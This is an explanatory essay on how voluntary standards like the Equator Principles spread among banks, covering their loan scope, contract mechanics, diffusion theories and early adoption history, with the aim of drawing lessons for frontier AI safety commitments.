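# How voluntary standards spread among competing firms: the Equator Principles and the lessons for frontier AI safety commitments

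## What the Equator Principles ask of banks

The Equator Principles are a voluntary standard for banks that finance large projects such as dams, mines, pipelines and power plants. A group of international banks launched the standard in 2003. A bank that adopts it promises to examine a project's likely effects on the environment and on nearby communities before it lends. It also promises to write environmental and social conditions into the loan contract, and to refuse the loan if the borrower will not meet those conditions.

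Banks compete for this business, and the checks cost time and money. A borrower who dislikes the checks can look for a lender that does not require them. Why, then, would banks bind themselves to a standard that no law requires? Companies that build the most capable AI models face a similar choice when they publish safety commitments that their rivals need not match, and there are more than twenty years of bank experience to study.

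### Project finance and the lender's exposure

Equator Principles (2020), the current text of the standard, defines project finance as lending in which the bank relies mainly on the revenues of one project, both for repayment and as security. With an ordinary corporate loan, the bank can rely on everything the borrowing company earns and owns. In project finance, the borrower is usually a company that the project's owners, known as sponsors, set up for that project alone. If the project is a dam, for example, the company repays the banks by selling the dam's electricity.

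A half-built dam behind a blockade sells no electricity, and few buyers would want it, so sponsors typically guarantee the loan during construction. The Equator Principles' *Guidance for EPFIs on Incorporating Environmental and Social Considerations into Loan Documentation* (2014) ("EPFI" is the official abbreviation for a signatory) explains that lenders lose their claim on the sponsors once the project has passed a set of technical and financial tests. A land dispute that stops construction may therefore cause losses for the sponsors first, while one that shuts a finished dam causes losses for the banks.

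Some of what the Principles require is thus ordinary prudence. The official Equator Principles website lists fewer project delays and lower credit risk among the benefits of joining. This is promotional material, but the mechanism behind these benefits is plausible. Prudence cannot fully explain the Principles, however, because a bank could run the same checks privately without making a public promise, and prudence alone gives it no reason to care about villagers who move without protest.

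Applying the Equator Principles is also costly. The text sets minimum project sizes partly because of the "significant costs involved in applying the framework". Norton Rose Fulbright titled its note on the latest revision *Revised Equator Principles may make projects more costly to finance*. The membership fee is small, at £7,500 for 2026 according to the Equator Principles' *Our Strategy* page. The larger costs are staff, consultants, delay and any business that goes elsewhere.

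Banks also rarely finance a large project alone. They form a syndicate, a group that shares one loan, which spreads the risk and pools their skill in monitoring borrowers. According to *Self-regulation in sustainable finance* (Contreras, Bos and Kleimeier, 2019), lead arrangers investigate the borrower and the project, negotiate the terms, draft the borrower's promises with lawyers and monitor progress, while participants only put in money. Banks that compete for one deal are partners in the next, and many syndicates include both banks that have adopted the Principles and others that have not.

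### Which loans the Principles cover

The fourth version, EP4, has been in force since 1 October 2020. It covers project finance, and advice on it, for projects that cost US$10 million or more. It also covers a corporate loan if most of the money goes to one project that the borrower controls, the loan runs for at least two years, and both the total loan and the bank's own share are at least US$50 million. Short-term bridge loans are covered if the borrower plans to replace them with one of these loans. Loans to refinance or buy an unfinished project are also covered if banks already financed the project under the Principles.

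The signatories reached this scope in stages.

| Version | Lending added | Size threshold | Other additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EP (2003) | Project finance | Project cost of US$50 million | |
| EP2 (2006) | Advice on project finance | Project cost cut to US$10 million | International Finance Corporation standards; complaint channels at each project |
| EP3 (2013) | Corporate loans for projects; bridge loans | Corporate loans of US$100 million in total | Greenhouse gas estimates; stronger rules on consultation |
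| EP4 (2020) | Refinancing and acquisition loans; more loans to governments | Corporate loans cut to US$50 million | Climate and human rights assessments |

The 2006 revision also extended the Principles to large expansions of existing projects, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Financial institutions announce revision of Equator Principles*. The third version, Equator Principles (2013), gives a threshold of US$100 million for corporate loans.

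A borrower's choice of loan can take a project outside the scope of the Principles. The Equator Principles Association's *The Equator Principles Implementation Note* (2020) gives examples. A US$80 million loan for a solar plant and the substation that connects it to the grid is covered, because the two count as one project. A US$1.8 billion loan for three unrelated factories at US$600 million each is not covered, because no single factory receives more than half the money. Project bonds are also excluded, even when a signatory underwrites the bond and lends to the same project.

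### From application to contract

The bank itself first sorts the project into a category, using a scheme from the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the arm of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies. Category A means potentially significant harm that is diverse, irreversible or unprecedented. Category B means limited harm, generally confined to the site and largely reversible. Category C means little or no harm. Most later duties depend on the category.

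The borrower then assesses the project's effects. A category A project always needs a full environmental and social impact assessment, which may cover resettlement, labour conditions, pollution, wildlife and alternative designs. Under EP4 the borrower must also consider human rights and climate risk, and must compare lower-emission options if it expects the project to emit more than 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. An independent consultant checks the work for the bank.

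The standard a project must meet depends on the country it is in. In "designated" countries, the bank tests the project against the host country's environmental and social law. Everywhere else, the bank tests it against the IFC's eight Performance Standards, on subjects such as land acquisition, biodiversity and Indigenous Peoples, and the World Bank Group's technical guidelines. The rationale is that designated countries already have strong laws and the capacity to apply them. A country is designated if it belongs to the OECD, a club of mostly rich market economies, and appears on the World Bank's high-income list. Signatories use these criteria as a proxy instead of assessing each country's laws and capacity. Thirty-five countries qualified on 1 March 2026, including Chile, Hungary and the United States. Singapore, which is rich but not an OECD member, did not.

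EP4 narrowed the gap between the two groups a little. A bank must now consider whether the IFC standards could serve as guidance on a project's specific risks in a designated country. In *The New Equator Principles* (2020), the law firm Milbank told clients to expect EP4's wider reach particularly in these countries. Other lenders may be stricter. The Equator Principles Association's *Guidance Note on the Selection and Scope of Work* points out that if a state export credit agency or development bank joins a loan in a designated country, the consultant has to consider full compliance with the IFC standards or that lender's own rules.

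A project that falls short of the standard can still get its loan. The client and the bank agree an action plan to close the gaps, and the bank may accept a "justified deviation". For example, the IFC standard calls for the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous Peoples if a project would move them off their traditional land. If it is unclear whether the client obtained that consent, the bank decides, with a consultant's advice, whether to treat the case as a justified deviation.

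The loan contract then turns these plans into obligations. The 2014 guidance from the Equator Principles sets out the usual devices:

- Conditions precedent are things the borrower must do before it can draw any money, such as delivering the impact assessment and a consultant's report on its management plan.
- Covenants are promises for the life of the loan: to follow the management plan and the action plan, to report at least once a year, to let the lenders inspect the site.
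- An event of default is a breach that entitles the lenders to cancel the loan, demand immediate repayment or seize the security.

Lenders sometimes want a default clause written specifically for environmental breaches. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Ensuring That Loan Documents Address Equator Principles and Trade Sanctions* calls this unnecessary if the other clauses are in place, since lenders can already terminate for breach of any of them. Default is a last resort under Principle 8. The bank first works with the client on a remedy and allows a grace period, and only then "reserves the right" to act. EP4 explicitly mentions calling a default, which the third version did not.

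The bank also pledges not to finance projects that do not comply. This pledge applies in full to project finance and corporate loans, but a bank that gives advice or a bridge loan need only ask the client to confirm that it intends to comply later. A borrower that breaks its contract faces default, while a bank that breaks its pledge faces no comparable legal consequence. The Equator Principles text disclaims any rights for, or liability to, anyone, so a farmer who loses land to a dam cannot use the Principles to sue the bank.

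### One signatory among three lenders

Suppose the sponsors of a hydroelectric dam set up a company, Dam Co, in a middle-income country outside the OECD. The dam will cost US$800 million. The sponsors put in US$200 million, and Dam Co seeks US$200 million each from North Bank, East Bank and West Bank. Only North Bank is a signatory. North and East are the lead arrangers, and West only contributes money. The reservoir will flood farmland and force an Indigenous village to move.

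The Principles apply because of the project's cost, so they would cover the loan even if North Bank lent only US$5 million. North Bank's reviewers place the dam in category A and, because the country is not designated, hold the project to the IFC standards. Dam Co hires specialists to write the impact assessment and consults the villagers. The independent consultant finds that the resettlement plan satisfies national law but falls short of the IFC standard on land, perhaps because it offers nothing to farmers without formal title. Dam Co and North Bank agree on an action plan that extends compensation to those farmers.

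East Bank may have looked only at construction costs and electricity prices. But the three banks lend under common terms, and North Bank will not sign unless those terms include the management plan, the action plan and the reporting duties, so the lead arrangers' lawyers write them in. An agent then administers the loan for all the lenders, and the syndicate can appoint North Bank as "environmental agent" to monitor these terms. Dam Co cannot draw money from East Bank or West Bank until it has met the conditions that North Bank required under the Principles. Neither of the other banks has adopted the Principles, and each may finance its next dam without an impact assessment, but on this loan they have the same covenants and consultant's reports as North Bank.

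The outcome would be less certain if East Bank had led the deal alone and settled for a thinner study. The Equator Principles Association covers a similar case, a two-part loan whose main lender is not a signatory. Before it commits, the signatory must make sure that the existing study addresses all the risks, or that someone carries out a study if there is none. North Bank would have to reopen the question of the study with Dam Co late in the negotiation, or stay out of the deal.

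North Bank's influence depends on Dam Co needing its money. If a fourth bank offers US$200 million without conditions, Dam Co can drop both North Bank and the action plan. North Bank cannot organise the other banks to prevent this, because the competition rules on the Equator Principles website forbid any collective boycott of a client and leave each lending decision to the individual bank. North Bank also has less influence once the loan is signed. In syndicated loans, lenders holding a majority of the loan commonly decide whether to call a default, so North Bank, with a third, might need a second bank's vote to call one over a breach.

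### Code, norm and count

EP4 is a voluntary code, a written set of rules that a firm chooses to adopt. The signatories vote on each revision, elect a steering committee and pay for a small office. This is an example of private governance, in which firms or other non-state bodies write and apply rules without a legal mandate. A norm is less tangible than a code. It is a shared standard of proper behaviour for a given kind of actor. If East Bank's managers came to feel that a respectable lender does not finance a dam without an impact assessment, they would hold the norm even if they had not signed the code. North Bank could sign the code and treat it as paperwork. A list of signatories therefore measures how far the code has spread, but is only indirect evidence about the norm.

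BankTrack, a campaign group that monitors bank lending, counted 126 institutions on that list in June 2026, down from 138 before a run of departures (*Tracking the Equator Principles*, 2026). The official Equator Principles' *Signatories & EPFI Reporting* page gives the same number. Sweden's export credit agency, EKN, later joined, on 24 September, according to the Equator Principles news page (2026).

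## Theories of how a voluntary standard spreads

Several explanations are consistent with a growing list of signatories. Bankers may have come to believe that a respectable lender checks how a dam will affect the people upstream. They may have copied other banks because they could not tell whether the checks were profitable. They may have wanted a good reputation with customers and campaigners, or hoped that a voluntary code would prevent legislation. These explanations lead to different predictions about who joins early, how banks behave after joining, and whether others follow when one leaves.

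### The norm life cycle

An influential theory by Finnemore and Sikkink describes how norms spread among states. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) reviews research on international norms, with examples mainly from women's suffrage and the laws of war. It concludes that a successful norm has a life cycle in which it emerges, cascades from state to state, and is finally internalized. Different people drive each stage, for different reasons and by different means.

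Norms emerge because people promote them, and Finnemore and Sikkink call these people norm entrepreneurs. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade military commanders not to treat captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs rely on persuasion because they can rarely coerce a powerful state, and their motives are hard to explain without empathy, altruism or belief in the idea. They also need an organisation to work from. Some set up their own, as Dunant did, and others work inside an existing body such as the World Bank, whose staff influence which norms it promotes. Economists there resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. The staff's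 influence matters for the Equator Principles, which take most of their substance from the World Bank Group's lending arm for private companies.

A norm reaches a tipping point when a critical mass of states has adopted it. Governments adopt it under domestic pressure before that point and because of other governments afterwards. Only twenty states gave women the vote between the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 and 1930, and none did so without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, even where no domestic movement was pushing for it.

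Twenty states were about a third of all states in 1930, as were the sixty that supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines by May 1997. By Finnemore and Sikkink's count, 124 states took up the land mine treaty that December. They offer a "tentative" hypothesis that norms rarely tip before a third of states have adopted them, which does not mean that a norm tips whenever a third have. They also concede that scholars had no theory of why norms tip and no way to predict where or when one would.

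It also matters which states adopt. A "critical state" is one without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. A ban on land mines needs the countries that make or use them, so it was important that France and Britain, both producers, announced their support for the treaty in mid-1997. Moral standing can also make a state critical, as it did South Africa under Nelson Mandela. A norm can survive the refusal of one critical state, as the land mine norm cascaded even though the United States turned against the treaty.

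During the cascade, the early adopters put pressure on the rest. Governments praise and censure one another, sometimes adding rewards or sanctions, while campaign networks and international organisations monitor compliance and publicise breaches. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that governments yield to this pressure for reasons of legitimation, conformity and esteem. Legitimation matters because a government with a bad name loses trust abroad, and its own citizens judge it partly by what foreigners say, which may weaken its hold on power. Conformity is the wish to belong by behaving as similar states do. Esteem is the wish of leaders to be well regarded by others and to think well of themselves. The evidence for conformity and esteem comes largely from psychological research on individuals, and they admit that it is difficult to generalise from this to states.

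At the last stage, internalization, people stop arguing about the norm. Hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote, for example. Much of this change comes from professional training, because doctors, lawyers and economists learn to take certain values for granted and then staff the offices that make policy. Following the same procedures repeatedly also helps. In a bank, internalization would mean that a loan officer asks for the impact assessment as routinely as for the audited accounts, without considering how campaigners or other banks might react.

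Many norms never get this far. Finnemore and Sikkink collect several hypotheses about which do. Clear and specific norms should fare better than vague ones, as should norms that protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially where the chain from cause to harm is short. A norm about lending starts at a disadvantage, because the construction company moves the villagers and the bank only lends the money. Campaigners have to link the loan to the harm themselves, and their choice of words can matter a great deal. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little headway while people called the practice "female circumcision", and gained support when they presented it as violence against women. Not everyone accepts that a norm's content decides whether it succeeds. The political scientist Richard Price pointed out that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons, yet only they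 became the subject of such a prohibition.

Scholars have since applied the life cycle to firms, but the one-third figure is harder to use there because it is unclear what to take a third of. The number of states is roughly agreed, whereas the total for banks could be every bank in the world, every bank that has ever joined a project loan, or the few dozen that arrange most of those loans. Researchers could also count dollars lent instead of banks. A researcher who chooses the denominator after seeing the adoption curve can nearly always find one that puts a third near the point where the curve bends.

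### Ten banks and their thresholds

Twenty years before that article, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) had worked out one reason why adoption might tip. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* studies choices between two options, such as whether to join a riot or a strike, in which the costs and benefits depend on how many others have already joined. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before the benefits of acting outweigh the costs for that person. Thresholds vary, and how many people end up joining depends on exactly how the thresholds are distributed.

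His example was a crowd of a hundred people in a square, but ten banks are enough to illustrate the idea. Bank 1 will adopt a standard even if no other bank has. Bank 2 will adopt once one other bank has, Bank 3 once two have, and so on to Bank 10, which needs nine. When Bank 1 adopts, it meets Bank 2's threshold, so Bank 2 adopts. That meets Bank 3's threshold, and the process continues until all ten have adopted.

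If Bank 2's threshold rises from one to two and the others stay the same, Bank 1 still adopts. Every other bank now needs at least two adopters and sees only one, so no other bank adopts. The number of adopters falls from ten to one, while the average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6.

Let F(n) be the number of banks whose threshold is n or less. If n banks have adopted in one round, F(n) will have adopted in the next, and adoption stops at a resting point, where F(n) = n. In the first industry F(0) is 1, F(1) is 2, F(2) is 3, and the count climbs by one each round until it reaches ten. In the second industry F(1) is 1, so adoption stops there. But F(2) is 3 and F(3) is 4, so if someone persuades a second bank to join, the rest will follow. The second industry has two resting points, at one bank and at ten. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* gives the possibility of several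 resting points as the main finding of Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work Granovetter built on.

A norm entrepreneur who persuades one reluctant bank to join, perhaps by picketing its branches, may bring in eight more without speaking to any of them. The same effort spent on Bank 10 would make it the second adopter, and the rest would also follow. The choice of target would matter more in an industry with more gaps in its thresholds.

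Granovetter argued from examples like these that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what the group does, or to assume that people acted together because they shared a norm. An observer of the two banking industries would probably write that bankers in the first cared about the environment and bankers in the second did not. He found the same sensitivity with more realistic numbers. He took a hundred people whose thresholds followed a bell curve around an average of 25 and varied the standard deviation. As it rose to roughly 12.2, the number of rioters crept up to about six. Just above that standard deviation, nearly everyone rioted, and he had no sociological explanation for the jump. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit his article with moving attention from the average level of interest in a group to how that interest is distributed.

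Chance also affects whether a standard spreads. Granovetter imagined a city where thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99 per cent and crowds of a hundred people form at random. In 37 per cent of the crowds, nobody is willing to start a riot. In another 14 per cent, one person starts and nobody is ready to go second. So about half the crowds produce no riot or a single rioter, though all are drawn from the same population. By the same reasoning, a standard could fail in one industry and succeed in another with equally willing firms. Chance matters more when there are fewer firms, and only a handful develop frontier AI.

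The shape of the adoption curve is also a poor guide to firms' motives. In the first ten-bank industry, adoption follows a straight line, with one bank joining per round and no tipping point. Suppose instead that the thresholds are zero, one and two for the first three banks and three for each of the other seven. The first three banks join one at a time, and then the other seven join at once. This curve looks just like a norm cascade, even though nobody in the example has praised, shamed or persuaded anyone.

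Some adopters influence a bank more than others do. *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy* (2024) distinguishes people who copy their contacts from people who copy their rivals, and banks that syndicate loans together are often both contacts and rivals. Granovetter showed how to weight such ties. Suppose a bank will join once half of a hundred other banks have, and 48 have joined. Twenty of the hundred are its regular syndicate partners, and 15 of those have joined. If the bank gives each partner double weight, it counts 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins.

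### When the first bank leaves

In Granovetter's simplest model nobody can leave, although he mentions that a "reverse bandwagon" is possible when people drift from one crowd to another. The ten-bank example can be extended to allow exit. In this version, all ten banks have joined, and each stays only as long as enough other members remain to meet its threshold.

Suppose ten banks have joined a standard one after another, and each stays only if enough others do. Bank 1 needs no other members, Bank 2 needs one, and so on up to Bank 10, which needs nine. If Bank 1 leaves for some other reason, such as a new chief executive or a hostile government, each remaining bank has only eight fellow members, so Bank 10 leaves. Bank 9 needs eight and now has seven, so it leaves next. The others follow in reverse order of joining until only Bank 2 is left, and it leaves because it needs one other member.

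If Bank 6 had left instead, the damage would have been smaller. Banks 10, 9, 8 and 7 would have followed, and the first five would have stayed, because the most demanding of them needs four others and has four. Losing a leader is therefore worse than losing a follower, even when the two banks are the same size. In the industry where seven banks have a threshold of three, the code is much sturdier, because any six banks could leave and the other four would stay.

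This collapse assumes that a bank needs as many other members to stay as it needed to join, which is probably too strong. By the time others leave, a member has trained its staff and rewritten its contracts, so it may need fewer. If each bank needs just one fewer to stay than it needed to join, Bank 1 can leave and nobody will follow. A bank could also need more to stay if membership disappoints it. *The dynamic threshold model of bandwagon innovations* covers both cases, since it allows an organisation's threshold to shift after it has decided, so that it takes up what it once resisted or resists what it once took up. A wave of departures is thus evidence about how much members have come to value the code for its own sake, as well as about who left first.

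### Copying because others may know better

The threshold model doesn't explain why a bank would care how many others have joined. One possible reason is that nobody in 2003 could be sure environmental checks would prevent enough bad loans to cover their cost, so a bank might reasonably treat other banks' decisions as evidence. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) modeled the consequences of this kind of inference.

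In one basic model of how adoption spreads, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that costs a half and is worth either one or nothing, with even odds. Each person has a private hint about its value and can see earlier people's decisions but not their hints. The same model can be applied to banks deciding whether to adopt a standard, assuming each bank's hint is right three times in four.

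The first bank has only its own hint and follows it. The second bank does the same as the first if its hint agrees with that decision, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. Suppose both banks join, and the third bank's hint is unfavourable. The first bank must have had a favourable hint, which cancels the third bank's, so the third bank has only the second bank's decision to go on. If each hint is right three times in four, the chance that the second bank would follow the first in joining was 7 in 8 if the standard is worthwhile and 5 in 8 if it is not. The third bank therefore puts the odds that the standard is worthwhile at 7 to 5, or about 58 per cent, and joins despite its own hint. The fourth bank knows that the third would have joined whatever its hint was, so it learns nothing from that decision and also joins whatever its own hint, as does every bank after it. This is an informational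 cascade, in which every bank behaves rationally.

The cascade can easily settle on the wrong answer. With hints of this quality, banks make the right choice about 81 per cent of the time. Ten banks that pooled their hints and followed the majority, tossing a coin to break a tie, would be right about 95 per cent of the time. The order in which banks decide also matters. If the best-informed bank goes first, all the others copy it, so Bikhchandani and colleagues advise anyone promoting a new practice to concentrate on well-informed early leaders. Finnemore and Sikkink's critical states have a similar place in the life cycle of a norm, but they matter because the norm depends on their conduct or draws on their moral standing.

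The two theories differ on what happens late in the process. Where other governments punish deviation, or people like to conform, each new adopter makes the practice harder to dislodge. An information cascade gains no strength from later adopters, because their decisions carry no information. One public announcement, even one less reliable than a single bank's private information, can be enough to make the next bank decide for itself. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite 84 growers in a New Mexico village who were offered a hybrid seed corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. Use rose from none in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947, then fell to 3 per cent by 1949 because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), still lists inaccurate decisions and fragile mass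 behaviour among the theory's main results.

Bankers do not fit the model perfectly, because they see more than each other's decisions. They talk to each other, and members of a syndicate read the same consultant's report on a project. But this extra information may not stop the copying. In *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion*, Rosenkopf and Abrahamson found that bandwagons formed in their model even when potential adopters heard about others' unprofitable experiences.

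### Copying in order to look proper

Sociologists who study organisations put less weight on whether the practice works. In *The iron cage revisited institutional isomorphism and collective rationality in organizational fields* (2000, first published in 1983), DiMaggio and Powell argue that organisations in an established field grow more alike even as each tries to change itself. They describe three processes that cause this. Coercive pressure comes from bodies that an organisation depends on, such as a development bank that will not co-finance a dam with commercial lenders without an impact assessment. Mimetic copying happens under uncertainty, as when a bank new to project finance adopts the procedures of a large and respected one. Normative pressure comes through the professions, because consultants and lawyers with similar training bring the same idea of good practice to the many banks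 they advise.

On this account, a bank joins to look like a proper bank, and joining alone gives it much of that benefit. Sociologists call the result decoupling, in which the bank signs, publishes a policy and appoints someone to run it, but its loan officers work as before. The theory of information cascades gives no particular reason to expect decoupling, because a bank that joined believing the checks would save it money has good reason to carry them out.

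*Contrasting Institutional and Game theoretic models to explain the Adoption Process* compares two assumptions about how managers decide whether to adopt a standard. In institutional theory, managers look back at how many organisations have adopted it and what kind they are. In the game-theoretic models economists use to study industry standards, managers estimate how many organisations will eventually join, and join only if membership will still send a useful signal at that point. A bank that looks ahead might join a standard with few members because it expects others to follow, or stay out because it expects so many to join that membership will no longer send a useful signal. Records of who joined and when are therefore informative only alongside evidence of what managers expected at the time.

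Organisations can also abandon a practice for different reasons than they adopted it. Bui's *On the Diffusion of Administrative Innovation* reviewed four theories of how management practices spread. In one, firms adopt a practice because it is in fashion and abandon it because of its performance. Bui concluded that each theory probably holds only under certain conditions.

### Codes as clubs

A bank may also join to get a benefit that only members can have. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) applies the economic theory of clubs to voluntary environmental programmes. In this account, some customers, investors and campaigners would reward firms that behave well, but they cannot tell which ones do and have little reason to trust a firm's own claims. A credible code gives its members a shared badge. Outsiders cannot use the badge, and one member's use of it takes nothing away from another's.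 Members' main cost is following the rules, and fees are a much smaller one.

Strict rules make membership more valuable but deter firms that would not gain enough from joining. New members make the code better known, at least at first, but a code that every firm had joined would do little to identify the leaders. A successful club should therefore stop growing at some point, and the bend in the adoption curve would then reflect the demands of membership rather than the spread of a conviction. The trade-off can be strong in government programmes. Nash, in *Government Clubs*, finds that the programmes offering businesses the largest regulatory benefits tend to have the fewest members, and attributes this to how officials design the programmes and match the rewards to the requirements.

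Some members of a club will claim membership but ignore its rules. Potoski and Prakash propose outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions as remedies, which they call "swords". These are expensive, and how many a club needs depends on its members and on the people whose good opinion they want. Sociologists might instead rely on peer pressure among members, and some firms break the rules because they lack the staff or knowledge to follow them. Clubs with sufficient safeguards can change conduct. Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, found that firms certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, on average polluted less and complied better with the law. Customers and campaigners can also fail to reward members who did everything they promised.

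In the club account, a firm that joins also risks the sponsors tightening the rules later, after it has spent money on systems and skills and would find it costly to leave. Signatories of the Equator Principles have some protection because they vote on each revision, but a bank that loses the vote must still accept the result or leave.

### Self-regulation to keep the law away

Firms, unlike states, are subject to legislatures, and can adopt a voluntary code to prevent a law. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, citizens who want regulation have to pay to organise and lobby for it. Firms move first, and can improve their conduct just enough that a campaign for a law is no longer worth its cost.

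Suppose, to take an invented example, that a law on project lending would be worth 10 to campaigners and that they would have to spend 4 to win it. If the banks do nothing, the campaigners fight for the law and come out 6 ahead. If the banks volunteer measures worth 6, a law would add only 4, so the campaigners would gain nothing by fighting for it. The banks then do only six-tenths of what the law would have required, and the campaigners are no worse off because they still come out 6 ahead. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out conditions under which such self-regulation leaves everyone better off. They also found that American firms reduced their toxic releases more where conservation groups had more members, which they took as a measure of the threat of regulation.

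On this account, banks do change their conduct, but only as far as the threat of legislation requires, and the change should fade if the threat does. There is also a free-rider problem, because a law would bind every bank and each would prefer that the others make the improvements needed to prevent it. That favours joint action by a few large banks with much to lose. The theory is harder to apply to project finance than to factories, because it is not obvious which legislature could threaten the banks when the bank may be in Amsterdam, the dam in Laos and the sponsors in Bangkok.

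### Where firms differ from states

Finnemore and Sikkink mention companies mostly in a footnote, where they note that environmental activists sometimes skip governments and lobby polluters directly, as in the campaign against McDonald's clamshell containers. Much of their scheme applies easily to companies, since campaigners can be norm entrepreneurs and bankers can feel embarrassed in front of other bankers. Companies differ from states in what they give up by adopting a norm and in what keeps them from abandoning it.

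A bank that insists on a better resettlement plan can lose the whole loan to a competitor that does not ask for one, whereas a country that gave women the vote in 1935 did not lose exports to countries that refused. Every new signatory leaves borrowers with fewer alternatives, which reduces the risk that other banks will lose loans by joining, but it also makes membership less of a distinction. Adoption could therefore speed up, or it could stall with a group of outsiders who profit from staying out. Norms can put states at a disadvantage too, as the norm against land mines does, but few benefit those who refuse so directly.

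Mergers also make it harder to interpret the number of signatories. The list gets shorter when two signatories merge, even though neither decided to leave. It stays the same length when a signatory buys a bank outside the Principles, though the checks may then extend to that bank's loans. Anyone counting signatories has to separate mergers and failures from decisions to leave, a problem that rarely comes up with states.

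A bank can legally leave the Equator Principles just by giving notice. A state can withdraw from most treaties too, but by then it has often changed its own statutes, which someone has to repeal. Banks that leave still lose what they have invested, and may attract more criticism than banks that never joined. To tell whether a norm outlasts membership, Finnemore and Sikkink suggest looking at how people justify their actions. When American officials explained at length why the United States had to keep using land mines in Korea, they showed that they recognised the norm against using them. A bank that leaves the Principles but takes care to say that it will go on assessing its projects is in a similar position, and it would be more worrying if the bank said nothing.

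Finally, managers answer to shareholders. A government seeks legitimacy from its citizens, but a bank's owners may want the business that a code turns away, and their views can change with the political climate. This also makes it harder to infer motives from what banks publish, because a manager who adopts a code out of conviction still has to give shareholders a business reason. A business reason would not refute the norm life cycle either, since Finnemore and Sikkink argue that following a norm is often in an actor's interest, and that norm entrepreneurs calculate carefully how to change what others want. Their more testable claim is that early adopters respond to campaigners at home and late adopters respond to their peers.

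The theories can all be true at once, and the threshold theory in particular is compatible with almost any motive for adopting a standard. But they differ enough that evidence about banks can favour some over others.

| Theory | Adoption curve | Why banks join | Conduct after joining | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm life cycle | Slow under pressure from campaigners, then fast; the change rarely comes before a third have joined | Early: persuasion and conviction. Late: legitimacy, conformity, esteem | Moves towards the standard and becomes routine | Rare after the cascade; leavers justify themselves |
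| Thresholds | Any shape; may stop at one bank | Any motive that grows stronger with the number of members | No prediction | Can spread, with the last to join leaving first, if a low-threshold bank goes |
| Information cascade | Quick agreement after the first few decisions, possibly on the wrong choice | Belief that earlier members knew something | Real, as long as the checks seem to pay | Sudden, at any level of membership, after new information |
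| Institutional imitation | Fastest among banks that share funders, advisers and doubts | To look like a proper bank | Decoupling is likely | Uncommon while respected peers remain |
| Club | Growth, then a plateau short of full membership | A reputation that only members can have | Depends on audits, disclosure and sanctions | When the badge loses value or the rules tighten; past investment slows it |
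| Pre-emption | Bunched around threats of legislation | To avoid a stricter law | Real, but only as much as the threat requires | When the threat fades or the law arrives anyway |

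## How banks came to adopt the Principles: histories and interviews

Ten banks from seven countries launched the Equator Principles on 4 June 2003. Some accounts give eight, but Amalric (2005), in *The Equator Principles: A Step Towards Sustainability?*, lists ten that adopted them on that date: ABN Amro and Rabobank (Netherlands), Barclays and the Royal Bank of Scotland (Britain), HVB and WestLB (Germany), Citigroup (United States), Crédit Lyonnais (France), Credit Suisse First Boston (Switzerland) and Westpac (Australia). Fifteen more institutions joined within a year. Amalric estimates that the signatories' share of the syndicated project loan market rose in that time from about 30 per cent to about 75 per cent.

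Only a few years earlier, commercial lenders had commonly argued that the World Bank's standards had nothing to do with their duty to shareholders. Wright's (2008) doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Environmental Governance in International Banking*, reconstructs what changed, using documents and interviews held between 2005 and 2007 with 29 people, 18 of them at banks. *The structuration of issue-based fields*, by O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer, covers some of the same ground with 28 interviews, mostly at nine campaign groups and ten signatory banks.

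### A template from the World Bank

The World Bank's president, Robert McNamara, introduced environmental review of its projects in 1971. Staff were to look at the damage a project might do and agree with the borrower on ways to limit it. The review became compulsory and fully funded only in 1987, after environmental groups enlisted several governments in a long fight against the Bank's management. Other public lenders then copied it. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development adopted an environmental policy in 1996, the IFC took over the World Bank's framework in 1998, and the export credit agencies of OECD countries pledged to follow in 2001.

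Wright argues that norms spread more easily to companies if states have already endorsed them. Campaigners who criticised a commercial bank could point to rules that governments had approved for public lenders, and ask why a private loan for the same kind of dam should meet a lower standard. Much of the argument over whether lenders should examine a project's effects at all had therefore taken place before commercial banks entered it, and the norm was already about thirty years old when the founders of the Equator Principles adopted it.

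Many commercial bankers told Wright that they had used the standards as a reference before 2003 and had sometimes required borrowers to comply. They said they did this piecemeal, without a policy.

### Campaigns against the lenders

During the 1990s many developing countries privatised power plants, roads and ports, and commercial banks increasingly financed projects that the World Bank would once have paid for. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) began to target these banks. The American branch of Friends of the Earth campaigned against Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley in 1995 over their links with the Three Gorges Dam in China. The Dutch branch campaigned against ABN Amro in 1997 over a gold and copper mine in West Papua. In 2000 the Rainforest Action Network, an American group, began a four-year campaign against Citigroup that included customer boycotts and full-page newspaper advertisements.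 Around the same time, Dutch groups organised letters and postcards to banks that financed palm oil plantations in Indonesia. ABN Amro and four other Dutch banks then wrote forestry policies, which many campaigners attribute to this pressure.

Project finance made sense as a target, even though it was less than 5 per cent of commercial banks' activity, because anyone can trace a project loan to a particular valley or village, whereas a general loan to an oil company is mixed with the company's other money.

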